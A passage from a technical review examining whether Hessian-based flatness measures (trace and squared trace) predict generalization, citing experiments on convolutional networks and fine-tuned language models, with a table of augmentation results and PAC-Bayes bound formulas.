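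This result doesn't contradict Liu, Xie and colleagues, because the loss changed from one checkpoint to the next. A trace that falls steadily during training contains little more information than the number of training steps. It also has only one value per checkpoint, so it can't explain why one task improves while another gets worse. But the result shows that the trace is a poor guide to when to stop pre-training.

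For convolutional networks, Taleghani and colleagues multiply the curvature for each class in the last layer by the squared size of that class's weights. They trained 84 versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different optimizers, learning rates, batch sizes and random seeds. The rank correlation between their measure and the generalization gap was 0.76, where 1 would mean that both ranked the networks in the same order. In further experiments, it was 0.44 for DenseNet-121 but only 0.12 for VGG-16. In the ResNet-18 runs, networks trained with SGD were flatter and had smaller gaps than those trained with AdamW, so the optimizer may account for part of the correlation.

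Their experiments with data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, show how the correlation can reverse between groups:

| Augmentation | Flatness measure (lower is flatter) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 73.5% |
| Random cropping and flipping | 4.33 | 82.1% |
| AutoAugment | 4.69 | 82.2% |
| Mixup | 5.04 | 80.6% |

Within each group of 20 runs, flatter networks had smaller gaps, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.73. But the group without augmentation was the flattest by far and had the worst accuracy. Lower confidence in the augmented groups is a likely explanation, since the measure contains the factor p(1−p). (The gaps reported for these groups are equal to the test error rates, although the paper defines the gap as a difference between losses.)

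Taleghani and colleagues also tried to stop training once the measure had stabilized, but in 40 runs it never did so within the limit of 100 epochs (passes through the data). These runs reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 79.7% when training stopped at about 40 epochs because the validation loss was no longer improving. The comparison therefore shows a benefit of longer training, not of using flatness to decide when to stop.

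O'Neill and colleagues studied language models before and after fine-tuning. Across nine models before fine-tuning, those with a lower trace per parameter tended to have higher task quality, with a rank correlation of −0.90. But larger models had higher quality and a lower trace per parameter. After correcting for model size, the correlation was only about −0.15.

They then scored 224 fine-tuned models based on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Within groups that shared a base model and a fine-tuning method, the correlation between validation loss and task quality ranged from −0.38 to −0.88. The trace predicted quality less well than validation loss in every group, and in one group a higher trace went with better quality. For a more direct test, they compared pairs of models whose losses differed by less than 0.01. The flatter model did better in 57% to 77% of these pairs, depending on the group,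 compared with 50% expected by chance. The highest figure came from only 22 pairs. Noise may also have hidden part of the effect, because they estimated each trace from only 64 sampled gradients (section 4).

The trace was more closely related to how well the models kept their general ability to follow instructions. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models on four data sets with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon. On all four, the Muon model was flatter and followed general instructions better. Across the eight models, this general ability had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the trace and −0.36 with the loss. This setup is closer to that of Liu, Xie and colleagues, who also changed the training algorithm and tested performance on other tasks. But with only four pairs, the trace may simply indicate which optimizer produced the model. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of passes through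 the data, models with a higher trace had slightly worse general ability but performed better on the task they were fine-tuned for.

Training methods that deliberately reduce the trace provide another kind of evidence. Zhang and colleagues average the gradients at θ + u and θ − u, where u is random noise, which cancels the effect of the slope and leaves that of the curvature. Fine-tuning a ResNet-34 this way raised test accuracy from 59.8% to 62.3% on aircraft, from 76.0% to 77.4% on indoor scenes and from 61.7% to 66.6% on retinal disease. In a larger comparison, the trace was 15.8% lower than with earlier methods, and accuracy was up to 2.4 percentage points higher.

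These gains don't show that the smaller trace caused the improvement. Training with ordinary noise, at θ + u alone, minimizes the same average loss and so penalizes the trace equally, but it improved accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the more random steps of training with ordinary noise. Their method also lowered training accuracy on the aircraft images from 100% to 95.8%, so it may have helped by preventing an exact fit to the training data.

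### The squared trace as a predictor

There is much less evidence about Tr(H²). The experiments on chemical models, convolutional networks and fine-tuned language models did not measure it. Granziol's objection applies to the Frobenius norm as well as the trace, since less confident predictions can increase both.

Tr(H²) does appear in some generalization bounds. *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (2022) follows a cloud of random starting weights through training. A gradient step with learning rate η changes a small volume of weight space by the factor det(I − ηH). Where the loss curves upward, the cloud contracts, so the trained weights end up in a narrower distribution that is further from the initial one. Each step therefore adds

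−ln det(I − ηH) = ηTr(H) + η²Tr(H²)/2 + …

to the bound. For ten outliers of 100 and a learning rate of 0.001, the Tr(H) term is 1 and the Tr(H²) term is 0.05. The bound adds up these terms over the whole of training, so a small Tr(H²) at the final weights is not enough to make it small.

The two traces may also decrease together. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) penalizes the trace while training networks to resist deliberately altered inputs, and reports that a lower trace went with a smaller standard deviation of the eigenvalues. If the mean and standard deviation of the eigenvalues both shrink, Tr(H²) shrinks too. It would then be hard to separate a correlation between Tr(H²) and test performance from the effect of the trace.

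If the trace is held fixed, a larger Tr(H²) may even be a good sign. In Harwani's example, the generalizing network's Tr(H²) was about 90 times that of the memorizing one, because its training examples shared hidden units. The soft rank points the same way. For eigenvalues well below γ, it is approximately

Tr(H)/γ − Tr(H²)/γ²,

so Tr(H²) lowers the predicted gap. At any γ, concentrating the same total curvature in fewer directions reduces the soft rank. With γ = 0.001, the soft rank is about 889 for the memorizing network and 55 for the generalizing one, although their traces are equal. Strictly, the theory behind the soft rank doesn't cover these two networks, because neither is a minimum once we add weight decay.
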